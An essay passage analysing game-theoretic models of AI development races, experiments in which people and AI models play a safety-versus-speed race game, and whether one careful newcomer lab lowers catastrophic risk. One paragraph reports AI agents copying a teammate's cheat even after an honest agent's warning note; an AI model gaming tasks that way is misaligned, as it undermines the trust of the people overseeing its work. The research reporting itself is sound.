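The calculation is different if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think AI research was close to this situation when they wrote, because organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Suppose there are n teams, all with the same safety level, and one of them lowers its level by a tiny amount. For each unit it gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival that is equally safe. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. The teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

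s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by planning to be reckless. Few teams skip precautions when the spread of capabilities, µ, is large, because doing so seldom changes who wins. But when µ is close to 0, recklessness determines the winner and no team takes precautions.

The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when µ is 2:

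| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity never lowers the risk, but the other two patterns have exceptions. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take safety risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. For example, when µ is 5 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Knowing more about rivals can also lower the risk. When µ and e are both 0.5, the risk with two teams is 67 percent if they know each other's capability and 78 percent if each knows only its own.

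In the model, a developer that expects its rivals' AI to have bad values has high enmity (e), so it will cut more corners to beat them. This matters for Musk's second argument, in which safety comes from the right developer winning. If the developer is right about its rivals, its entry could still be worthwhile. The model can't be used to determine whether it is, because all teams that take the same precautions are assumed to build equally safe AI.

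### Luck and secrecy

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. They write about two states developing a dangerous military technology, with AI as one of their examples. Each state again has a score equal to its capability minus its safety level, but a higher score now gives it only a better chance:

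chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is in the race. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 57 percent of the time if m is 1 and 95 percent of the time if m is 10. Risk generally grows with m, because a state has little reason to sacrifice safety for a lead that probably won't affect who wins.

The effect of information on safety depends on how decisive the race is. A state that learns its rival's capability may discover that the two are far apart and feel less pressure to race, or that they are close and cut its precautions drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is very decisive. In the case they plot, this happens when m, their measure of decisiveness, is above about 6. They suggest that m is high when a new technology is an iteration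 of an existing one, which describes many new AI models fairly well.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had 4 missiles, compared with its own 40. Secrecy made that race worse, while publicity worsened the race to launch a satellite. The US government gave speed a low priority until it saw Sputnik in October 1957, and it launched its own satellite four months later. These cases fit the theory but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

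They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's technology is as dangerous as the winner's, each state chooses up to 50 percent less safety in the version where no state knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. Each state still bears the full burden of its own precautions, but those precautions now prevent only part of the danger. Frontier AI is closer to this case, because several labs train and release powerful models even when they aren't in the lead.

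### Three labs, 18 months

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster labs develop AI when they compete than when a single limit binds them all. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. There are three labs, and each one's computing power doubles every six months. Each lab uses 5 percent of it for safety research, chooses a share for research on more capable models, and uses the rest to serve customers.

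In any month, the chance of a catastrophe depends on how capable the models are, how fast they are improving and how much the lab has learned about safety:

hazard = (danger of the current model + danger per step × speed) × exp(−safety knowledge)

A year of safety research at the usual 5 percent cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64 percent. A lab that goes slower therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage, but it also spends more months there.

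A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the future profits of all of them. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A lab that arrives a year before two tied rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together.

### Where the pressure comes from

Suppose the labs are deciding whether to take one more month. Gan uses V for the value of that month, which is the fall in cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added together) if all the labs arrive a month later. Under a common rule, nobody gains or loses ground, so the only cost is that profits arrive later. If r is the monthly discount rate, the labs should accept the delay when

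V ≥ r

A lab that decides alone makes a different calculation. Its delay makes every lab safer, but with N labs it counts only 1/N of the benefit because the rest goes to its rivals. This is the hazard externality. The delay also lowers its chance of the prize, at a cost of κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The lab accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N, which is the same as

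V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. With three labs, the hurdle is then about 8.3 percent a month, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Ordinary discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of it, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for the prize for 7.5. Suppose V is 6 percent. Three labs deciding together would take the extra month, since it costs them 0.25 percent. A lab deciding alone would refuse it, because it would count only 2 percent as its own benefit, against a cost of 2.75 percent.

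The calibrated model gives these results:

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
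| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If every lab also had to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6 percent in a race and 4.1 percent under a common rule. Racing labs would offset part of the benefit by putting the other 75 percent of their compute into capability research and going faster.

In the table, the risk is 69 points higher under racing than under the common rule. How much of that gap is due to the contest depends on whether it is removed before or after the labs' neglect of hazard. Removing the contest first closes 63 points. If each lab first had to count all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest would then close only the other 27 points. The order matters because each force makes the other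 worse, since a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take larger risks for the same prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the gap.

The inputs are illustrative, and none of these figures is a forecast. Gan took the three companies, the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set κ at the value that makes racing labs spend 50 percent of their compute on research. That 50 percent is therefore an assumption, and the model shows only how strong the contest would have to be to explain it.

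If the assumed risk at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, and the contest's average share of the gap drops to 44 percent. Surveys of AI researchers have put the median estimate of catastrophic risk at 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates are not limited to a race at full speed. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push labs past 50 percent. The common rule in the table nearly halts capability research, leaving it about one part in 1,700 of each lab's compute. The milder version, with a 12-month limit, still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

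### What one more lab does

The rows that change the number of labs are the most relevant to premise 4. A third lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent, and a fourth raises it to 81 percent. Gan holds the industry's total hazard at any given speed constant as labs are added, so the increase comes entirely from stronger incentives to hurry. In another version, each new lab adds its own hazard. Labs may then slow down a little as their number grows, but the total risk still rises with each lab from one to five.

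These figures assume that the new lab is as advanced as the others. xAI may not be, since Musk himself says it is behind Anthropic. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when all the labs know each other's capabilities, only the runner-up puts pressure on the leader, and even the runner-up has no effect if it is far enough behind. A new lab therefore does the most harm when it is highly capable.

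The jump to 95 percent also shows how much the model leaves out. Labs that devote 95 percent of their compute to research and 5 percent to safety have none left to serve customers. They can do this in the model because Gan doesn't include customer revenue in their goals, but a real company would run out of money.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also predicts that competition weakens safety. In its model, firms share a fixed pool of resources that they can spend on speed or safety, whereas each new lab in Gan's model brings its own computers. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

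They also find that with enough firms, each will race even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would mean a loss of 20 for every firm, and otherwise brings the winner a gain of 10. Even the winner expects to lose 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), so all the firms would be better off if nobody built it. But a firm that stays out while others race expects to lose 8, while a firm that joins with a one-in-four chance of winning expects to lose only 6.5. Musk gave much the same reason for starting xAI. In this model, the reasoning is rational for each firm but leads them all to an outcome none of them wants.

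Having fewer firms doesn't guarantee safety either. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but lowers the risk of disaster in some markets and raises it in others. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may lower the risk when there are few firms, because they can then invest in both speed and safety.

### When rivals stop without being told to

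The labs in these models choose their speed once, but real companies can watch each other and change course. One reply to the race models is therefore that a company that wants to survive has its own reason to slow down if the danger is large and visible.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. If either firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can occur that ends both firms' profits; otherwise there is no danger. "Pacing" means developing AI at speed g, and "racing" means developing it at speed 1. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises the logarithm of its profits by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by β.

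Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, and the rate of disaster is constant once capability is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5. When the rate of disaster is below 0.5, both firms are better off racing, and no agreement to pace would last. When it is above (1 − g)α, or 1, a firm benefits from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so a permanent race is not stable. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can be stable, and both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

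So the reply is correct if the danger is high enough, but a danger too small to stop the companies can still be far too large for the public. Firms that race forever at any constant rate of disaster, however small, will eventually have one. They accept this because later profits are worth less to them and because, by Fudenberg and Koh's assumption, they ignore everyone else's losses.

Companies can also slow down together only if they know what their rivals are doing, and AI firms often have internal models more capable than the ones they have released. In the middle range, each firm keeps to the agreed pace because its rival would start racing if it caught the firm cheating. A firm that can hide its cheating for a time L gains a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival reacts, and the rival can never close that lead. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a disaster rate of 0.75, pacing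 survives only if L is at most about 0.27, where 1 is the time it takes to gain one unit of capability at full speed. If the disaster rate is above 1, pacing can survive however long cheating stays hidden.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, reaches a similar result in a model where a firm that stops can't start again. If the firms have very unreliable information about each other's progress, both may race until disaster is certain. If the information is precise enough, they always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first, and a disaster may happen before they do. When the firms have little confidence that the other is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

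This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually makes a race more dangerous. Their teams move only once, so they can use information only to decide how many corners to cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn, which lets them enforce restraint. The AI industry is more like the second case, since companies release new models every few months. Fudenberg and Koh's result also gives some support to Musk's interest in honesty, though it would help for a developer to be candid about its own unreleased models, rather than for its chatbot to be truthful.

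*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a simpler version of the reply. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to build whatever the other does. Now let W be the benefit of winning, D the cost of a catastrophe and p the chance that the AI causes one. If the other side pauses, building is worth (1 − p)W − pD, while pausing too is worth 0. Pausing is therefore better when

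p > W / (W + D)

The threshold is 10 percent if a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if the two are equally large. Above the threshold, the race is a "stag hunt", in which each side wants to pause if the other pauses but still wants to build if the other builds. Each side therefore needs assurance about what the other is doing.

Each side also acts on its own estimate of p. A developer that believes its AI is unusually safe, perhaps because the AI seeks the truth, may put p below the threshold for its own AI and well above it for its rivals' AIs. It would then refuse to pause even if its rivals were willing. If its confidence is mistaken, it has prevented an agreement that would have protected everyone. The risk has not clearly deterred governments so far. Tan points out in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China have been accelerating their investment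 in AI while acknowledging that it could lead to a global catastrophe.

### Does going slower make AI safer?

All of these models assume some link between speed and risk, and their conclusions depend on it. In Gan's main calibration, when racing labs delay by a month, what they learn about safety removes about 10.8 points of cumulative hazard. The extra month of exposure to dangerous models adds only about 2.6, so delay is worthwhile. If safety research taught the labs nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and labs would not slow down, whether racing or bound by a common rule. Someone who doubts that researchers can make AI much safer before building it therefore has a consistent reason to reject the model's case for delay.

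Gan's model also fixes how much each lab spends on safety, so it predicts that labs will rush, but not that they will neglect safety. If labs could choose, they would move compute from customers to safety, since serving customers earns them nothing in the model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, every precaution slows a lab down.

In practice, safety and product quality often go together. Businesses want AI that follows instructions, and work on reliability can improve both the product and its safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, and predicts that fierce competition will lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. A race to be first can even lead to *too much* safety research if its returns are high compared with those of other research. But the same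 paper finds that frontier companies neglect research on unlikely catastrophes, work that customers can't see. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also accepts that competition need not reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can all change the result.

### The case against a single developer

Taken literally, the race models imply that monopoly is safer than competition. A single lab has no one to race and no rival to bear part of the hazard, so Gan's condition becomes V ≥ r, the same as under a common rule. *Racing to Ruin* similarly finds that when firms can observe each other perfectly, competitors never stop earlier than a monopolist would.

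But the models count only one kind of bad outcome. If a company builds an AI that obeys it perfectly and then uses the AI to rule everyone else, that counts as a success in Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI to prevent this outcome. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) treat concentrated power as a danger in its own right, along with "value lock-in", in which the moral and political views of one time become permanent before people can improve on them. They say racing makes every other danger worse. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues that monopolies took over radio and the internet after an initial period of innovation, and warns that the same could happen with AI.

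A single developer's mistakes could also go uncorrected. In Gan's model, labs know exactly how dangerous their AI is, whereas a real developer has to guess. A monopolist that wrongly believed its AI was safe would see no value in another month of testing, and would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to prove it wrong. More developers mean more potential critics, but each developer acts on its own guess, so if two labs think a model is too dangerous to train and a third disagrees, the third will still train it.

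Gan's figures allow a rough comparison of these dangers if we assume that domination by one company would be as bad as a catastrophe, and that three competing labs would rule it out entirely. In the main calibration, a single lab has a 94 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and three racing labs have a 25 percent chance. The race is better only if a monopolist that avoided a catastrophe would be more than 73 percent likely to dominate everyone. In the milder calibration, the chances are 96 and 75 percent, and the threshold falls to 22 percent. Many people would put the danger of an AI monopoly above 22 percent, so the case for competition is reasonable if the risk of losing control of AI is moderate, but much weaker if that risk is as high as Musk's warnings sometimes suggest.

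The fear of monopoly is less of an argument against a common rule. Gan's rule leaves all three labs in business, competing for customers and able to expose each other's mistakes, and only stops them from competing on speed. The rule has to bind every lab, because one lab's restraint achieves much less in the model, so somebody must set the limit and check that the labs obey it. An agreement among competitors to slow down can raise problems under competition law, though Gan distinguishes it from an agreement to fix prices. A government that enforced the limit would gain a great deal of control over AI, and people who fear one company having that control may not be much happier for a state to have it.

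## How do people and AI models behave when they are put in a race?

In most race models, players choose the action with the highest payoff. Real people might be more careful or more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this by having people play a small race for money. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) then gave the same game to AI models.

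### How to play

Two players each run a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. The two companies also share 4 units of income each round in proportion to their speed, and choosing Safe costs 1 unit. A player's income for the round is therefore:

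| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round, and after every later one, it ends with a probability of 0.2, so the average race has nine rounds and nobody knows which will be the last. The company with more steps then wins 100 units, or each company gets 50 if they tie. But a company that wins or ties may suffer a setback, which wipes out everything it has earned in the race. The probability is

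maximum risk × (number of Unsafe choices / number of rounds)

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A company that loses the race keeps its small income and can't suffer a setback.

Here is a short race between two players, Ann and Ben, with a maximum risk of 60 percent:

| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann's income | Ben's income | Ann's total steps | Ben's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
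| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 |

The race ends after round 5, and Ben wins by half a step. He has 108.4 units, but he chose Unsafe in three rounds, so he has a 36 percent chance of losing them all. On average he would keep 69.4. Ann keeps her 6.6 units for certain. If Ben had chosen Safe in the last round, his risk would have been only 24 percent, but he would have tied with Ann and kept an average of 43.3 units instead of 69.4.

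Two players who always choose Safe expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe expect 61 each if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. Above a maximum risk of about 13 percent, both would therefore do better if both always chose Safe. But a lead of half a step is enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does has only a 10 percent chance of a setback and expects about 99 units, so always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium strategy there, nor is it at the other two risk levels.

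### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 of them finished. They were 28 years old on average, and 44 percent were from South Africa. Everyone who finished received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, with 100 units worth £2. To measure how much risk they liked to take, each person also chose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

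From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, but they did not. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The 10 percent group did not differ significantly from the others in an analysis that adjusted for nationality, age and sex.

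Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. In the main version of the simulation, according to Pham and colleagues, 99, 98 and 2 percent of choices are Unsafe at the three risk levels, from lowest to highest. Real people chose Unsafe less often than the simulated players when the risk was low and far more often when it was high. The simulation fits the human results best when earnings hardly affect which strategy players copy, so that they copy a strategy worth 20 units more 55 percent of the time instead of nearly always.

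People's taste for gambles didn't predict their choices either, and their rival's last move was a much better predictor. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. At those odds, someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe 45 percent of the time would choose it 66 percent of the time. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also chose it somewhat more often later.

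Position in the race mattered less than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but cause and effect are hard to separate because choosing Unsafe is also how players get ahead. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses of the race's history in advance, and they warn against treating the associations as causes. The most convincing association is with the rival's last move. It fits what economists have found in other repeated games, where many people respond to a move with the same move.

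### What AI models did

Pham and colleagues had seven AI models, not including Grok, each play 30 races of the two-player game against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average of 56 percent. Three versions of Google's Gemini Flash ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

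The players responded to risk very differently, which the averages don't show. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices at each risk level, excluding the first round for people.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
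| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly to the level of risk. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so its average Unsafe rate of 33 percent describes hardly any of its races.

People also differed from one another far more than copies of the same model did. When the team sorted the human players into four types, 39 percent were cautious starters and 50 percent were aggressive starters who tended to match their rival's moves. The rest either took risks to catch up or kept doing what they had been doing. GPT-5-nano was a cautious starter in 99 percent of cases, while two of the Gemini models never were. So a model with the same average as people may behave quite differently from them. The rival's last move best predicted the next choice for both people and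 Claude Sonnet 5. It barely helped predict the choices of GPT-5-nano, which depended more on the gap between the companies.

These results don't show that one developer's models have a safer character than another's. Pham and colleagues also told models that the executive running their company was cautious or risk-loving. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer that let an AI set the pace of its research could apparently make the AI careful or reckless by changing a sentence in its instructions.

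The models may not have fully understood the game, either. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model that was not one of the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. In another test, the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story around the game then shifted the share of Unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points when P meant Safe, but made no difference when Q did. The seven models might have understood the game better than Qwen, but without their comprehension results it is unclear how much of their play was strategy.

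### Three to five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with more companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. The companies still divided 4 units of income per round, and the leader still won 100 units.

| Share of Unsafe choices | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither AI model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew. This is only weak evidence against the race models that predict a steady rise in risk, because each figure comes from only 30 races. Adding companies also reduced each company's income per round and made the instructions longer, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of competition.

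Being behind had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. GPT-5-nano chose it 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. But when its instructions described a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe more often as a leader (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent), probably because the copies most inclined to choose Unsafe had already moved into the lead. For GPT-5.4-nano, position made almost no difference.

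### Can a safe player who is behind change the race?

A truth-seeking developer that trails the leaders, as Musk says xAI does, would be in a difficult position in this game. Choosing Safe never closes a gap. A company that is one step behind has to choose Unsafe in two more rounds than its rival to draw level, and being truthful doesn't help it advance faster. It must either stay behind or take more risks than the company it is chasing. The results from human players suggest that the leader will often respond to those risks by taking more too. The game leaves out other ways a real developer might catch up, such as hiring better researchers.

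The same pattern offers some hope, since people were more likely to choose Safe after their rival had done so. But no treatment shows that a safe player leads others to choose Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han never assigned a player to always choose Safe, and the AI models in the two-player game played only against copies of themselves. A rival's Safe choice may also have been a response to the player's own earlier caution.

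Vaid planted honest agents among teammates, not rivals. In one experiment, an honest agent left a note in the shared record saying that it had stopped work and why. The note had almost no effect. With it, 78 of 84 agents still copied a teammate's cheat, compared with 81 without it. In another experiment, 18 of 84 agents cheated when there was a warning in the team's chat, compared with 54 without one. The warning may not explain the whole drop, because in that test the record didn't show that the cheat had been accepted. Still, the results suggest that a careful developer would have to deliver its warnings in a way that others notice.

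Players in the human experiment couldn't send messages, but after each round both could see the other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. They still chose Unsafe more than half the time. This counts against the idea that openness between competitors is enough to make them careful. The experiment doesn't test whether openness works when customers or a government can watch and punish a reckless company, because no one in the game had that role.

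### A £2 prize and a private setback

The winner's prize was worth £2, and a setback cost a player little more than that. People may be more careful when they could lose a company, or less careful when they could gain a trillion dollars. The experiment also can't show that competition made anyone less safe, because every player had a rival and there was no group without competition for comparison.

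In this game, a setback hurt only the company that suffered it, which is the largest difference from race models such as Gan's. The game therefore leaves out the hazard externality, and the loser escapes the winner's setback, which it would not do in a real catastrophe. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and one player always chooses Unsafe. A rival who opens with Safe and then copies every move finishes half a step behind. In a nine-round race, the rival keeps about 17 units for certain, while the winner expects only 12. Losing is the better result, but it would not be if the winner's setback wiped out both companies. The experiment can't show whether players who shared the danger would slow down because losing would not protect them, or speed up because others would bear part of the harm.

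Finally, individuals made choices that in a company would involve executives, engineers, lawyers and investors. A role-playing game called Intelligence Rising comes closer to this, with teams that run technology companies and governments. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what the game's organizers saw in 43 sessions, at least 39 of which included AI experts. The story ends badly for everyone if any team's most advanced AI is unsafe. Companies close to the finish still tended to ignore safety until the very end, or tried to get governments to pay for it. In quite a few sessions, the runner-up attacked the leader. Few sessions produced an agreement to slow down or build the AI jointly, and at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret.

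Companies in the game were also less than candid. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes the organizers' finding that companies emphasized safety to governments while "often deprioritizing it internally". A truth-seeking competitor would need to expose this kind of dishonesty. But these are the recollections of three people who helped design the game, ran the sessions and decided what the teams' actions achieved. The sessions are better evidence of how a race can go wrong than of how often it does, because the same people wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early.

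## What changes if one competitor is more careful or more honest than the rest?

Premise 4 is that a truth-seeking developer does more good than harm by joining the race. The race models give some idea of how much harm one more competitor can do, even a well-meaning one. How much good a truth-seeking developer can do depends on how its care combines with everyone else's.

### Weakest links and best shots

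Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described several ways people's separate efforts can combine into something they share. The smallest effort determines the outcome in a weakest-link problem, while the largest determines it in a best-shot problem. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the difference with a city under attack. The city's safety depends on the lowest point of its wall if it has a single wall of uneven height, but on the highest wall if it has several.

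Suppose one developer cares enough about avoiding a disaster to keep the risk at 5 percent, while another would stop at 20 percent because it has less to lose or finds precautions more expensive. The overall risk is 5 percent in a best-shot problem, but in a weakest-link problem it is 20 percent however careful the first developer is. Adding a third developer that would stop at 30 percent leaves the best-shot risk at 5 percent but raises the weakest-link risk to 30 percent.

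Having at least one good developer is enough only if safety is a best-shot problem, in which the best effort determines the outcome. Parts of AI safety are like this. For example, if one lab discovers how to detect deception inside a neural network and publishes the method, every lab can use it. But if any leading lab can cause a catastrophe, preventing one is much closer to a weakest-link problem, because every one of those labs has to succeed.

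Hirshleifer argued that people neglect a shared good most in best-shot problems, where they can leave the work to whoever is most eager to do it. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) confirmed in laboratory experiments that free riding was greatest in best-shot problems and least in weakest-link ones. A lab with a reputation for excellent safety research might therefore lead its rivals to do less of their own.

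In a weakest-link problem, one developer can still improve the outcome by acting first. The two developers above could stay at a risk of 50 percent if each expected the other to be careless, since extra care would be wasted. Varian shows that if one moves first and the other can see what it has done, they end up at 20 percent. A good example can therefore help a group whose members expect each other to be careless, but it can't make the group safer than its least concerned member is willing to be.

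### Five developers and a sixth

One developer's precautions reduce the total risk that *any* developer causes a catastrophe a little, so this isn't quite a weakest-link problem. Suppose there are five developers, each with an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.95⁵, or 77.4 percent, which leaves a 22.6 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. The table shows how a perfectly safe developer could change that risk.

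| Situation | Risk from each of the others | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, none perfectly safe | 5% | 22.6% |
| A safe developer replaces one of the five | 5% | 18.5% |
| A safe sixth developer enters and the others don't react | 5% | 22.6% |
| A safe sixth enters and the others hurry | 6% | 26.6% |
| A safe sixth enters and helps to halve the others' risk | 2.5% | 11.9% |

Replacing one developer with a perfectly safe one removes only about 4 points of risk, and adding a perfectly safe developer removes none by itself. Musk started xAI as a new lab rather than taking over a reckless one and reforming it, so his entry can have made the world safer only by changing what other developers do.

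A real newcomer also brings some risk of its own. If that risk is e, and its entry lowers the risk from each of n rivals from p to q, then for small risks the entry helps roughly when

e < n × (p − q)

For example, a newcomer with a 1 percent risk would have to bring five rivals down from 5 percent to about 4.8 percent each to offset the risk it adds, and one with a 5 percent risk would have to bring them down to about 4 percent. A newcomer could therefore do good without being any safer than its rivals if it had enough influence on them, while even a perfectly safe one would do harm if it made them hurry at all. Defenders of premise 4 have to show that the newcomer reduces its rivals' total risk by more than it adds, and its good character is only part of that case.

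The example assumes that the developers fail independently. If all five used the same flawed training method and would fail together or not at all, the overall risk would be 5 percent. Replacing one of them with a safe developer would not lower it, because the other four could still fail. But if the safe developer found the flaw and persuaded the others to fix it, the risk would disappear.

### When one lab slows down alone

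Gan also estimated how much difference one careful lab makes. When all three labs in the model race, each spends 50 percent of its computing power on capability research and the risk is 75 percent. Gan then held one lab to a lower share and let the other two respond.

| Careful lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab is careful | Risk if all three are equally careful | Part of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
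|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

In the last row, the careful lab almost stops, as a common rule would require every lab to do. Its rivals slow down too, but only from 50 to 35 percent. If they had not reacted at all, the risk would be about 61 percent by Gan's formula. So of the 18 points that the careful lab removes, about 14 come from the danger it no longer creates and only about 4 from its influence on the others. A new entrant can't reduce the risk by those 14 points, because it created no danger before it arrived.

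Because of its restraint, the careful lab finishes about four years after its rivals. By Gan's formula, its chance of winning the commercial prize falls from a third to about 1 percent, so few investors would fund it.

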